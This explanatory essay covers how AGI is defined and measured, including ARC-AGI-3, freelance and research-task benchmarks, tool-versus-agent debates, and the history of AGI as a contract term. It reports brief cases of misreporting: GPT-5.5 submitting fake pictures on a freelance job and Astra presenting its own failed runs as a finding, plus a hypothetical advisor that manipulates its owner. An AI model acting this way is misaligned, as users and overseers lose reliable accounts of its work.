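A machine can do well on tests of knowledge and skill because its developers gave it enormous amounts of practice. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) therefore treats skill as a product of intelligence and defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill. Comparing the efficiency of two systems requires accounting for what each knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. If two people reach the same standard at a card game, one after three games and the other after three hundred, they are equally skilled. By this definition the first is more intelligent, unless she already knew a similar game.

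In Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Language models did poorly on it until they began to reason in steps before answering. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, later suspected that models had been trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports, as one sign of this training, that Google's Gemini 3 named the correct colours for some of the numbers in its reasoning, although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour.

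The new test, also called ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. The player gets no instructions, not even on how to win. A player might press a key, notice that a block has moved, and gradually work out that the block has to reach a gap in a wall. The games use basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, but no words, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". In later levels, the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

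Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100 percent of the games therefore means some people solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all.

The score depends on how many actions the machine takes compared with a person. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the machine takes a, then:

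level score = (h ÷ a)², with h ÷ a counted as no more than 1.15

If people need 10 actions, a machine that takes 20 scores 25 percent and one that takes 100 would score 1 percent. Squaring the ratio further lowers the scores of machines that try everything until something works. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, so a machine that matches the human baseline for three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40 percent. The baseline includes only people who finished the level, so it is stricter than one based on everyone who tried. Time spent thinking between moves does not affect the score.

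When the test came out in March 2026, the best result from a leading model was 0.5 percent, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

By September, Astra had scored 62.7 percent on 55 of the private games with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 percent with an adapter that uses OpenAI's own features. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier moves, and the software condenses the record when it gets too long.

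Memory seems to account for most of the gap. Astra could evidently work out the games but often failed to retain its findings. Its score with the standard harness ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent, depending on how much it reasoned before each move, while its score with the adapter was above 96 percent at all six settings.

ARC Prize now reports both scores because they measure different things. The standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, and the foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, since the human players did not lose their train of thought after every move. The adapter also contains no advice about the games. In the foundation's earlier trials, a harness researchers had built around a few of the games raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game and left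 it at 0 on another, so the 97.1 percent mostly reflected the researchers' ingenuity.

With the adapter and its maximum reasoning setting, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected machines to need more exploration than people even after they learned to finish the games. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, far more than the human testers were paid, which was roughly $13 for each game they tried and $5 more for each one they finished. Chollet's idea of efficiency can cover many resources, but the test counts only actions.

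The result is strong evidence that Astra can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game, but it is less clear how far this ability extends beyond such games. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that tests like this may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Keeping the games private prevents a model from memorising them, but it can still practise on thousands of similar ones. ARC Prize itself does not claim that Astra is AGI, because much of life lacks the fixed rules and definite endings of its games.

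Even so, the result counts against a claim the foundation made in March. *ARC-AGI-3* argued that the reasoning of current models depends on how much they know about a subject, while human reasoning does not. The designers built the games to need almost no such knowledge, and within six months a model had a nearly perfect score.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index measures whether AI agents can complete paid projects without help. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese press report, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built it from 240 jobs that freelancers had done through the website Upwork. The jobs were in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, and together the projects were worth more than $144,000, or about $600 each. Human reviewers compare the agent's work with the professional's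 and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5 percent of the projects. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1 percent in July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra.

Better models were only part of the reason for the rise. In the July tests, a second agent acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent the work back until it was satisfied or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the other models. American export controls stopped its run after 218 projects, but 新智元 reports that it would still have come first, with 14.6 percent, if it had failed all of the remaining 22.

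Human review is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tested whether AI could do the grading. The AI graders ranked the models in roughly the right order but overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold. Judging the work takes many of the same skills as doing it. On one job, for example, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a three-dimensional model, and a grader could find this out only by opening the model and looking at its shape.

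The index gives no credit for a project that is almost right. That makes sense for a measure of what agents can do alone, but it understates their value to a freelancer, who could save hours of work by taking an agent's almost-right project and fixing the last few mistakes.

### A research organisation's own tasks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work, including coding, planning research and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports the October results. Graders scored the models against lists of what Epoch expects from an employee's work. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Astra, met 65 percent of these requirements on average.

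Epoch would have rejected every one of these pieces of work, or sent it back for revision, if an employee had submitted it, so "65 percent" does not mean that the work is about two-thirds automated. The requirements the models missed may also have been the hardest. For example, Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and set their limits on text length so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the failures as an important finding about those models. A colleague who trusted the report would have been worse off than one who had no report. On another task, Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphic style, but the model still produced a cluttered chart, while the human designer made a simple one.

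Hong and colleagues removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt and Epoch had partly automated it. Removing it is sensible if the test is meant to measure what remains to be done. But if a test drops each task once machines master it, machines will always look inadequate. Nilsson's employment test would have the same problem if its list of jobs kept changing.

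*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch graded six models in November and that none met its standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two scored about the same on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would make it hard for them to notice what needed improving.

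Epoch's tasks are a small sample from one unusual employer, and a different sample can reverse the models' ranking. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, though it did poorly at software engineering. Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect the most advanced models to matter most and deliberately left out others, such as government and real estate. A company choosing a model for its own office may learn little from either ranking.

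### One model's results side by side

Astra has results on enough tests to show how uneven its abilities are:

| Test | What the model has to do | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve extremely hard mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Complete tasks on a computer | 72.6% |
| Epoch's tasks, October | Do a research organisation's work | 65% of requirements |
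| Remote Labor Index | Complete freelance projects | About 21% of projects |

Astra's scores in mathematics and freelance work can't be compared directly, because the FrontierMath score is the share of problems it solved, while the Epoch score gives credit for parts of a task. Still, Astra has almost no room to improve on the tests in the first two rows and a great deal on the test in the last. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at the Wharton School, has called the later Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". The phrase fits a model with a very wide range of abilities but no dependable minimum level of performance.

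Speed also affects how useful a score is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the OSWorld result took roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations, which might be fine for a job that runs overnight but not for someone waiting for the task to finish.

After two technology executives claimed that AGI had arrived but gave no definition or test, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed. It found that no test is generally accepted and that nobody had directly tested Astra for some of the proposed abilities. It found evidence only from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain from how they built the machine.

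Some of the other proposed tests are harder to carry out. The coffee test needs a robot, and Nilsson's employment test covers a whole range of jobs. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and would treat success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. Developers prefer tests that a computer can run and mark in a few days, so the evidence is strongest for abilities that are easy to test this way.

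### Why a machine can prove a theorem and fail at office work

Also in September 2026, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. An internal model produced the proof, and Astra put it into a form a computer could check. AGI Society points out that the internal model is more capable than Astra, so its proof is not evidence of what Astra could have done alone. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the difficulty of finding approximate solutions, with a version for the proof checker Lean. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

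These results go beyond what human experts had managed, so a lack of intelligence cannot fully explain the failures at ordinary work. Part of a better explanation is how easily answers can be checked. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that current models can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and can get exact feedback on whether an answer is right. Mathematics meets both conditions. A model can practise on millions of problems marked by a program, and it can make many attempts at a new proof while the checker rejects the bad ones. If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, 500 attempts have a 99 percent chance of producing at least one correct proof.

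Five hundred attempts at a floor plan would help a client much less. No program can identify which plan the client would accept, and the Remote Labor Index showed that AI graders often score work too highly. The client would have to look through the plans, which could take longer than drawing one. A client's brief may also leave out requirements, such as that the family hates open kitchens, whereas a mathematical problem fully specifies what counts as a solution.

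Success on open mathematical problems is also counted differently from success on freelance projects. If a laboratory tried its model on 200 famous open problems and the model solved six, those six solutions would make history even though it had failed on 97 percent of the problems. A model that completed 3 percent of freelance projects would have one of the worst results of 2026. The Remote Labor Index counts every project, whereas people seldom hear about the theorems a machine fails to prove.

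Small errors also add up over long tasks that have no checker. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete a 100-step job without a mistake only about 37 percent of the time. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) examines how success falls as tasks get longer, measuring length by how long a person would take. GPT-4 had an even chance of completing a four-minute task, while Anthropic's later Mythos model had an even chance at 16 hours. But success still fell with length in nearly the same way. For models since GPT-4, the tasks they complete half the time are about five times as long as those they complete 80 percent of the time. For people the ratio is about 25, so their reliability falls much more slowly.

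Mineault and colleagues think this is partly because people notice when something is going wrong and change their approach. They asked several leading models of late 2025 to build an app for practising simple chess endings. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code for the board, then filled it with impossible positions. One coding agent had already loaded a chess library that could have checked the positions, but did not use it to do so. Newer models may well pass this particular test. Astra, which had nearly perfect scores in mathematics, later showed the same weakness when it misread its own failed experiment.

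Mineault and colleagues trace the cause to the training data. Written text records what people concluded more often than how they noticed a mistake, and developers mostly improve the abilities that their benchmarks measure. As a remedy, they propose training models on evidence of how people think, such as eye movements, spoken thoughts and brain activity. It is uncertain whether this would work. Existing large recordings of brain activity mainly cover vision and language, which AI already handles well, so researchers would first have to collect suitable data.

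*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) offers a different account, in which gaps remain even as models improve. A model is like a bridge on pylons, where the pylons are the things it knows and the planks between them are its guesses. If half the gaps are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, the average gap is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80 percent of the walk on the long gaps, so the average gap length over the walk is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. The 5-metre average therefore makes the bridge look safer than it feels to walk on. Doubling the number of pylons cuts the gaps to 1 and 4 metres and makes every step safer, but the walker still spends 80 percent of the walk on the longer gaps.

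This is a mathematical model, not a measurement of any AI system, and developers can train on known weaknesses instead of adding pylons everywhere. But it explains why a high average may not be enough to make a system useful. A walker who can see the pylons can use the short spans and find another way past the long ones. Likewise, someone who can tell which of an AI system's answers to trust can benefit from it even when its average is too low to rely on blindly. Astra's user would have needed to know that the failed runs came from a badly chosen limit, but the report presented them as a discovery.

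## Does a higher level contain the lower ones?

A scale of levels suggests that anyone who has reached a higher level has already mastered the lower ones. School works roughly like this, since someone who can solve quadratic equations can almost certainly add fractions. If machine intelligence worked the same way, a machine with general intelligence would also be a good tutor, a reliable reader of the literature and a useful thinking partner, and nobody would have to build or test those abilities separately.

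### AI-complete problems

The ladder picture gets some support from the idea of an AI-complete problem, one that a machine cannot fully solve without general intelligence. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with the NP-complete problems of computer science, which include many timetabling and packing problems. A fast method for any one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all the others. The analogy implies that a machine that could fully solve one AI-complete problem could solve every other problem in AI. In the early 1990s the usual examples were seeing and understanding language as well as a person does.

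Tutoring looks AI-complete if the tutor has to deal with whatever a pupil brings up. A pupil stuck on a compound interest problem may not know what a loan is, and a tutor who knows only algebra can't help with that. Reading can require just as much. Someone judging a trial of a treatment for Raynaud's may need to notice that the first test was in January and the last in July, when fingers are warmer anyway. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls building a machine that can answer ordinary questions on any subject "an AI-complete problem". He adds that anyone who could do so could probably also build an AI with a decent understanding of what people intend.

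These arguments apply only to the full problem. The cognitive tutors and Hakken were useful despite being narrow, so a useful tutor or reader is not evidence of general intelligence. The analogy with NP-completeness is also loose, because computer scientists have proved that any NP-complete problem can be converted into any other, but nobody has shown how to convert a vision problem into a tutoring problem. Researchers once listed machine translation as AI-complete, and language models now translate well, so either translation never needed general intelligence or the models have a good deal of it.

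Agüera y Arcas suggested to Musser that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it gains much broader abilities. In people, language is separate from reasoning, and someone who loses the ability to speak after brain damage may still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas sees no such separation in language models, which can also use other programs for tasks they do poorly.

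*Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (2025) explains the reasoning behind this. A model that predicts text well enough should be able to do any task, provided the user can find a prompt that can be continued correctly only by doing the task. For example, a model has to translate to continue "The French for 'the kettle is boiling' is", and it has to teach to continue a page headed "Long division, explained patiently to a nervous ten-year-old". But the paper warns that this does not guarantee good performance. A model might predict nearly all text well and still be poor at something people seldom write down, such as a tutor's decision to wait a minute before giving a hint.

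Developers once built SCHOLAR for geography, MYCIN for infections and Deep Blue for chess, and none of these systems could do another's job. Now they can turn one language model into a tutor, a literature reader or a coworker by changing its prompt and the software around it. Both the Harvard physics tutor and one version of OpenScholar used GPT models. This reuse is the best practical evidence for the ladder, because an improvement to the shared model can help with all three jobs.

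### Doing a task and teaching it

Stockfish finds better moves than any person, but it is little help to a learner who asks why a move is good, because it chooses moves by searching a vast tree of possible continuations, each ending in a numerical score. A club player who always loses to it could say "your knight has nowhere to go", which a beginner can use in the next game. Language models can put reasons into words, but the strongest model is not always the best teacher. In *StudentBench*, one of the smaller models produced gains equivalent to a human tutor's.

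A more capable model could presumably learn to explain things better too. The harder problem is that a client and a learner may ask the same question and need different replies. A client who asks for the solution to 2x + 6 = 12 wants to hear that x is 3, and would be irritated to be asked "What could you do to both sides to get rid of the 6?" A learner may be better served by that question, because they would get no practice from being told the answer.

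In the trial of GPT Base and GPT Tutor, the same model harmed students' exam results when they used it as an ordinary chatbot, but not when it had teachers' material and instructions to give hints. A general system may therefore have a tutor's abilities without behaving like a tutor. Someone has to tell it whether the user is there to learn or to have the work done, and a user who is there to learn may still prefer to have the work done.

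### Three numbers instead of one

If the levels form a ladder, any two systems can be ranked. To test this, we can score each system on performance, generality and autonomy, and count one system as at least as high as another only if it scores at least as high on all three. The table uses Morris and colleagues' scales for performance and autonomy, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale for generality.

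| System | Performance | Generality | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish as a chess trainer | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| ChatGPT in 2023, answering questions | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Stockfish rates higher than ChatGPT on performance and autonomy but lower on generality, so neither is above the other. Stockfish's generality rating and ChatGPT's autonomy rating follow from the definitions of the levels. In practice, neither system has all the other's abilities, since Stockfish cannot write a letter and the ChatGPT of 2023 played chess badly.

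This kind of ranking is a partial order, meaning that it ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. For example, AlphaZero ranks above AlphaGo because it is more general, plays Go better and needs no more human help during a game.

Adding the numbers would rank every pair, but the ranking would depend on the weights. With equal weights, Stockfish scores 9 and ChatGPT 6. If generality counts three times as much as each of the others, Stockfish scores 11 and ChatGPT 12. The sums are also doubtful because nobody has shown that the step from level 1 to level 2 is as large as the step from level 4 to level 5, or that a step in generality equals a step in autonomy.

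Even though the levels form only a partial order, a machine at level 5 on all three scales would rank at least as high as every other machine, however the scales are weighted. A ladder therefore describes the endpoint of progress better than it describes the systems people use now. But the highest autonomy is wrong for someone who wants to practise chess, so the machine would contain a good practice partner only if it could do less when asked and reliably did so. Researchers have argued since 2012 about whether advanced AI can be built to hold back in this way.

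### Tool AI

The Singularity Institute, a charity since renamed MIRI, warned that an AGI with the wrong goals could destroy humanity. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the institute in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) and objected that it simply assumed an AGI would be an agent. He offered Google Maps as an alternative model. It plans routes far better than he could, but it only displays the best one, and he can ignore it or ask for another.

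Karnofsky's tool and agent both start by calculating from the available data which action would score highest on some measure. The tool then displays that action, its likely effects and the main alternatives, while the agent carries out the action. He argued that programmers can separate calculation from execution in nearly all software, so they could build an AGI without the execution step. He thought this should be "our default picture of how AGI will work". A tool might misunderstand a question, but he saw no reason to expect it to deceive its user.

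He also answered some objections. A tool that needed more data could explain what to collect and let people collect it. Some people might build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals, but he doubted that anyone so reckless would apply the institute's theories of safe goals. He thought security measures to stop them from launching an unsafe agent would be a better response.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute, replied that "show the user a plan" is simple only in English. *Superintelligence 16*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, illustrates the difficulty with a factory owner who asks how to make as many paperclips as possible. One program searches for the plan that would produce the most paperclips if the owner followed it. Another searches for the words that would lead the owner to produce the most. Both only print text, but the second would make a plan sound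 better than it is if that led the owner to produce more paperclips. *Superintelligence 16* recommends the first design, though it warns that the owner might still overlook something perverse in the plan. It may also be impossible for anyone to check the plan, for example if it is a DNA sequence for a protein that is supposed to cure cancer.

Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's claim that software normally gives advice. A car adjusts its fuel mix without the driver's input, and share-trading programs buy and sell in microseconds. People just notice the programs that consult them. Developers involve a person when that person's advice is worth the cost and delay, which happens less often as programs improve.

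### The pressure towards agents

The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will displace tools for two reasons, the first of which is speed. Suppose an order takes ten minutes, five for a program to choose a supplier and five for a manager to approve the choice. A program ten times as fast cuts the total to five and a half minutes, but even an infinitely fast one can at most double the company's speed as long as the manager has to approve each order. The better the program gets, the more the company gains by removing the manager.

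The second reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A program that can order another blood test will diagnose some patients better than one that has to work from the existing record. A program that chooses its own training examples can concentrate on the ones that are hard for it. Gwern adds a short proof that agents can do everything tools can, since an agent can always give an answer without acting. An agent can also do better than a tool wherever action helps.

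This is the ladder argument in its purest form, and it is hard to fault as a claim about ability, though it assumes, as Gwern acknowledges, that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting. It also leaves out trust. A homeowner may prefer a guest who doesn't know the combination to the safe, even though a guest who knows it can do everything the other can, including leaving the safe alone.

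### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Bostrom divides advanced AI into four types. The table shows what each might do for a family that wants a holiday in Rome.

| Type | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Only answers questions | Names the cheapest week to go |
| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits for the next | Books the flights for that week |
| Sovereign | Acts on its own towards goals that may be long-range | Runs the family's travel for years |
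| Tool | Has no design for pursuing goals | Lists flights for the family to sort |

According to *Superintelligence 15*, from the same reading group, Bostrom holds that each of these types could more or less imitate the others. An oracle could design a sovereign, for example, and a sovereign could choose to only answer questions. The types therefore have the same ultimate capabilities and differ in how people try to control them. If each type contains the others, none of them is a higher level of intelligence, even though the sovereign looks like the highest.

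These types of AI also can't be clearly ranked by danger. An oracle may be easier to contain than a genie, but it gives great power to whoever asks the questions. A sovereign might be quite ordinary, since an AI that did an office job by itself would count as one. Bostrom even sees an advantage in building an explicit agent. If designers keep its goals separate from its beliefs about the world, it may be easier to predict than a supposed tool whose internal search has taken an unexpected direction.

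### General ability from many services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned whether general ability has to belong to a single machine. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed "Comprehensive AI Services", a model in which many systems each do a bounded job, such as translating a text or designing a part. Drexler argued that AI research is itself a collection of human tasks, so if AI can gradually automate human tasks, it can also automate AI research, including the development of new services. The whole collection could then become general, and eventually superintelligent, without any one system rewriting itself or pursuing goals of its own.

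Drexler's collection differs from the switchboard of 22 specialists that could not keep bees because it includes a service for making new services. Asked about bees, it would develop and test a beekeeping service. In the slides for a talk that year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he wrote that the "C" in the model's initials, for "comprehensive", fills the role of the "G" in AGI. In this model, the higher level contains the lower ones as parts, as a hospital contains a surgeon and a pharmacist although neither can do the other's job.

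A system with a bounded task can still have broad knowledge. Drexler's example is translation, which could benefit from deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology. The system would use that knowledge to translate a text and then stop. He concluded that AGI agents offer "no compelling value" beyond what services provide. He did not consider services inherently safe, since they could help people do harm or build dangerous agents. His model also includes agents with limited tasks, and he presented it partly as a description of AI development and partly as advice.

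### What the agents of 2025 and 2026 show

Karnofsky was right that programmers can separate the two steps, since the same language model can advise or act depending on its harness. But tools did not remain the default. Companies now sell agents that write code, browse the web and complete paid projects, and in Feng and colleagues' levels, designers choose how much human approval an agent needs. Bostrom's types have also become hard to tell apart, because the same model can be an oracle at one time and a genie at another.

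The spread of agents and some evidence about how they work fit Gwern's prediction. Kosmos can search for papers and run code to follow up its own findings, which a system limited to a fixed set of documents could not do. His claim about learning had less support at first, because language models acquired most of their early abilities by predicting text that people had written, without taking any actions. Gwern notes that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, learned to imitate agents from such text. The success of this training weakens the case that intelligence requires action, but GPT-3's imitation of agents shows that leaving action out of training does not guarantee that a model will be a tool rather than an agent.

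Drexler's forecast is harder to judge. He expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but acknowledged in 2023 that a single language model could provide many of them. However, the finished products often have several parts. King reports that scientific agents commonly divide their work among components for planning, searching the literature, coding, analysis and criticism. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026), Drexler cites such compound systems as support for his forecast, and argues that today's "agentic" software organises work on set tasks instead of pursuing its own goals. In the newsletter *Import AI 441*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) credits Drexler with foreseeing that people would first encounter powerful AI as a set of services rather than as one inscrutable agent.

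SWE-agent and Kosmos support Drexler's description, because each starts with a task from a person and stops when it has finished. But his model allows for such agents, so they cannot show that he was right about more ambitious ones. Buyers plainly value agents that handle longer and less closely specified jobs, and "bounded" describes agents less well as their jobs expand in this way. A request to keep a company's software working, for example, has no obvious end, unlike a request to fix one fault.

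People have also stayed involved longer than the argument about speed might suggest. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, code review caused delays, as in the example of the manager's five minutes, but people kept reviewing. An approval step is worth its delay as long as it catches enough mistakes, so the pressure to remove it will depend on how reliable the agents become as well as how fast they are.

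## Who decides that a level has been reached?

Nobody has the authority to decide that a machine has reached AGI, although a company that uses an AI agent can decide for itself how many of the agent's steps a person must approve. No regulator certifies AGI, as The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out. Researchers have used the term to describe an ambition, companies have used it to advertise, and lawyers have used it to divide up property.

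### Where the term came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud first used "artificial general intelligence" in a little-noticed 1997 paper on military automation and the risks of new technology. Burnell and colleagues quote his definition, which covers systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can work almost anywhere that would otherwise need human intelligence.

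Shane Legg came up with the same term independently. The Chinese commentary *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (Huxiu, 2026) recounts that in 2001 a group of researchers was planning a book about machines with the full range of human intelligence. By then people were using "artificial intelligence" for chess programs and spam filters, so the group wanted another name. It considered "real AI" and "synthetic intelligence" before Legg, who had just finished a master's degree, suggested "artificial general intelligence" on the group's mailing list. The group settled on it in 2002, and Ben Goertzel and a co-editor published the book under that title in 2007. Around 2005 a stranger joined an online discussion and said he had invented the term. The others looked it up and found Gubrud's paper.

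The name helped a small group recognise one another when their ambition was unfashionable. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s, during one of the field's periodic slumps, people thought anyone who talked about building "real thinking machines" was "a nutcase".

The book defined the term differently from Gubrud, so the term had at least two meanings before any company used it. The book's definition required a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was created. It did not mention people. A machine that did every existing job from a fixed stock of skills could meet most of Gubrud's definition and fail the book's, while a slow but flexible learner might do the reverse.

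According to AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, companies such as OpenAI revived interest in AGI in the 2010s. They first used the term as shorthand for machine intelligence that would rival and then surpass people's, and later made it central to their marketing.

### The AI effect and its opposite

The AI effect is the habit of no longer calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it. Musser describes how the field redrew the boundary between people and machines after programs won at chess and Go, and again after chatbots appeared. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed up the habit by defining intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet, a definition no machine could ever meet.

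It is sometimes reasonable to drop a test after a machine passes it. Deep Blue showed that fast search was enough for grandmaster chess, which was a good reason to stop using chess as a test in 1997. Dropping a test is harder to defend if the critic can't explain what it was supposed to detect and how the machine passed without having it.

Companies, by contrast, are tempted to declare success, because doing so can attract customers, investors and staff. Musser observes that the leading AI companies are now trying to remove the boundary that the field used to keep moving. For several years, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on where the boundary lay, which gave OpenAI another reason to care about it.

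### AGI as a contract term

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI technologies". According to Huxiu, a clause limited Microsoft's rights because OpenAI had promised that AGI would benefit all of humanity. Microsoft could profit from the technology until OpenAI's board declared that AGI had been achieved, because AGI would be too important for one company to own.

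The board had a large stake in its own verdict, since declaring AGI would take valuable rights away from Microsoft. The definition in OpenAI's charter, with its "most economically valuable work", was also too loose to settle a dispute. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the companies' attempts to find something firmer:

| Agreement | How the companies would recognise AGI | What AGI would change |
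|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board would declare it | Microsoft would lose its rights to the technology |
| 2023, according to press reports | OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit for its earliest investors | The same |
| October 2025 | OpenAI would declare it and an independent panel of experts would verify it | Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights, and any rights to OpenAI's research methods that had not already expired in 2030 |
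| April 2026 | No test | Nothing |

Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it isn't a measure of intelligence. A program that only placed advertisements might earn $100 billion, while a machine with every human ability might earn little if competitors sold the same abilities cheaply. The reported wording also referred to systems with the *ability* to generate the profit, so someone would still have had to forecast whether a system could earn it.

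The final decision moved from OpenAI to the panel. In February 2026 the two companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for recognising it had not changed. They replaced the arrangement two months later, before OpenAI had declared AGI and given the panel a claim to verify.

Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, subject to a total cap but "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause had gone. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, confirmed this in September, telling reporters that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger.

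Huxiu warns against reading a motive into this sequence, because companies change contracts for many commercial reasons. Still, two companies with billions of dollars at stake tried a board, a sum of money and a panel before settling on dates, such as the end of 2032, which anyone can verify without an expert.

### The claims of September 2026

Brockman's confirmation came at the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, which he ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report of the briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that Brockman was treating AGI as a marketing term.

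Brockman was a little more specific in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He thought that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would cross "most people's AGI threshold", which is a prediction about other people's definitions. When the interviewer suggested that AGI might require continuous learning, Brockman replied that what matters is whether a system can learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs. He considered it a detail whether the system does this by changing its weights or by writing notes to itself. Hendrycks and colleagues had given GPT-5 no marks for storing long-term memories, so the assessment of a system that relies on notes depends a good deal on whether they count as long-term memory.

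His colleagues gave different answers. Huxiu reports that about a week earlier Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the company was not quite at AGI but that by the end of 2026 it would have an internal system he would call AGI. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said the company was 80 percent of the way there. Altman has also called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). OpenAI's official launch posts listed benchmark results and did not mention AGI.

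Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less cautious, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived" and crediting Astra. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay arguing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

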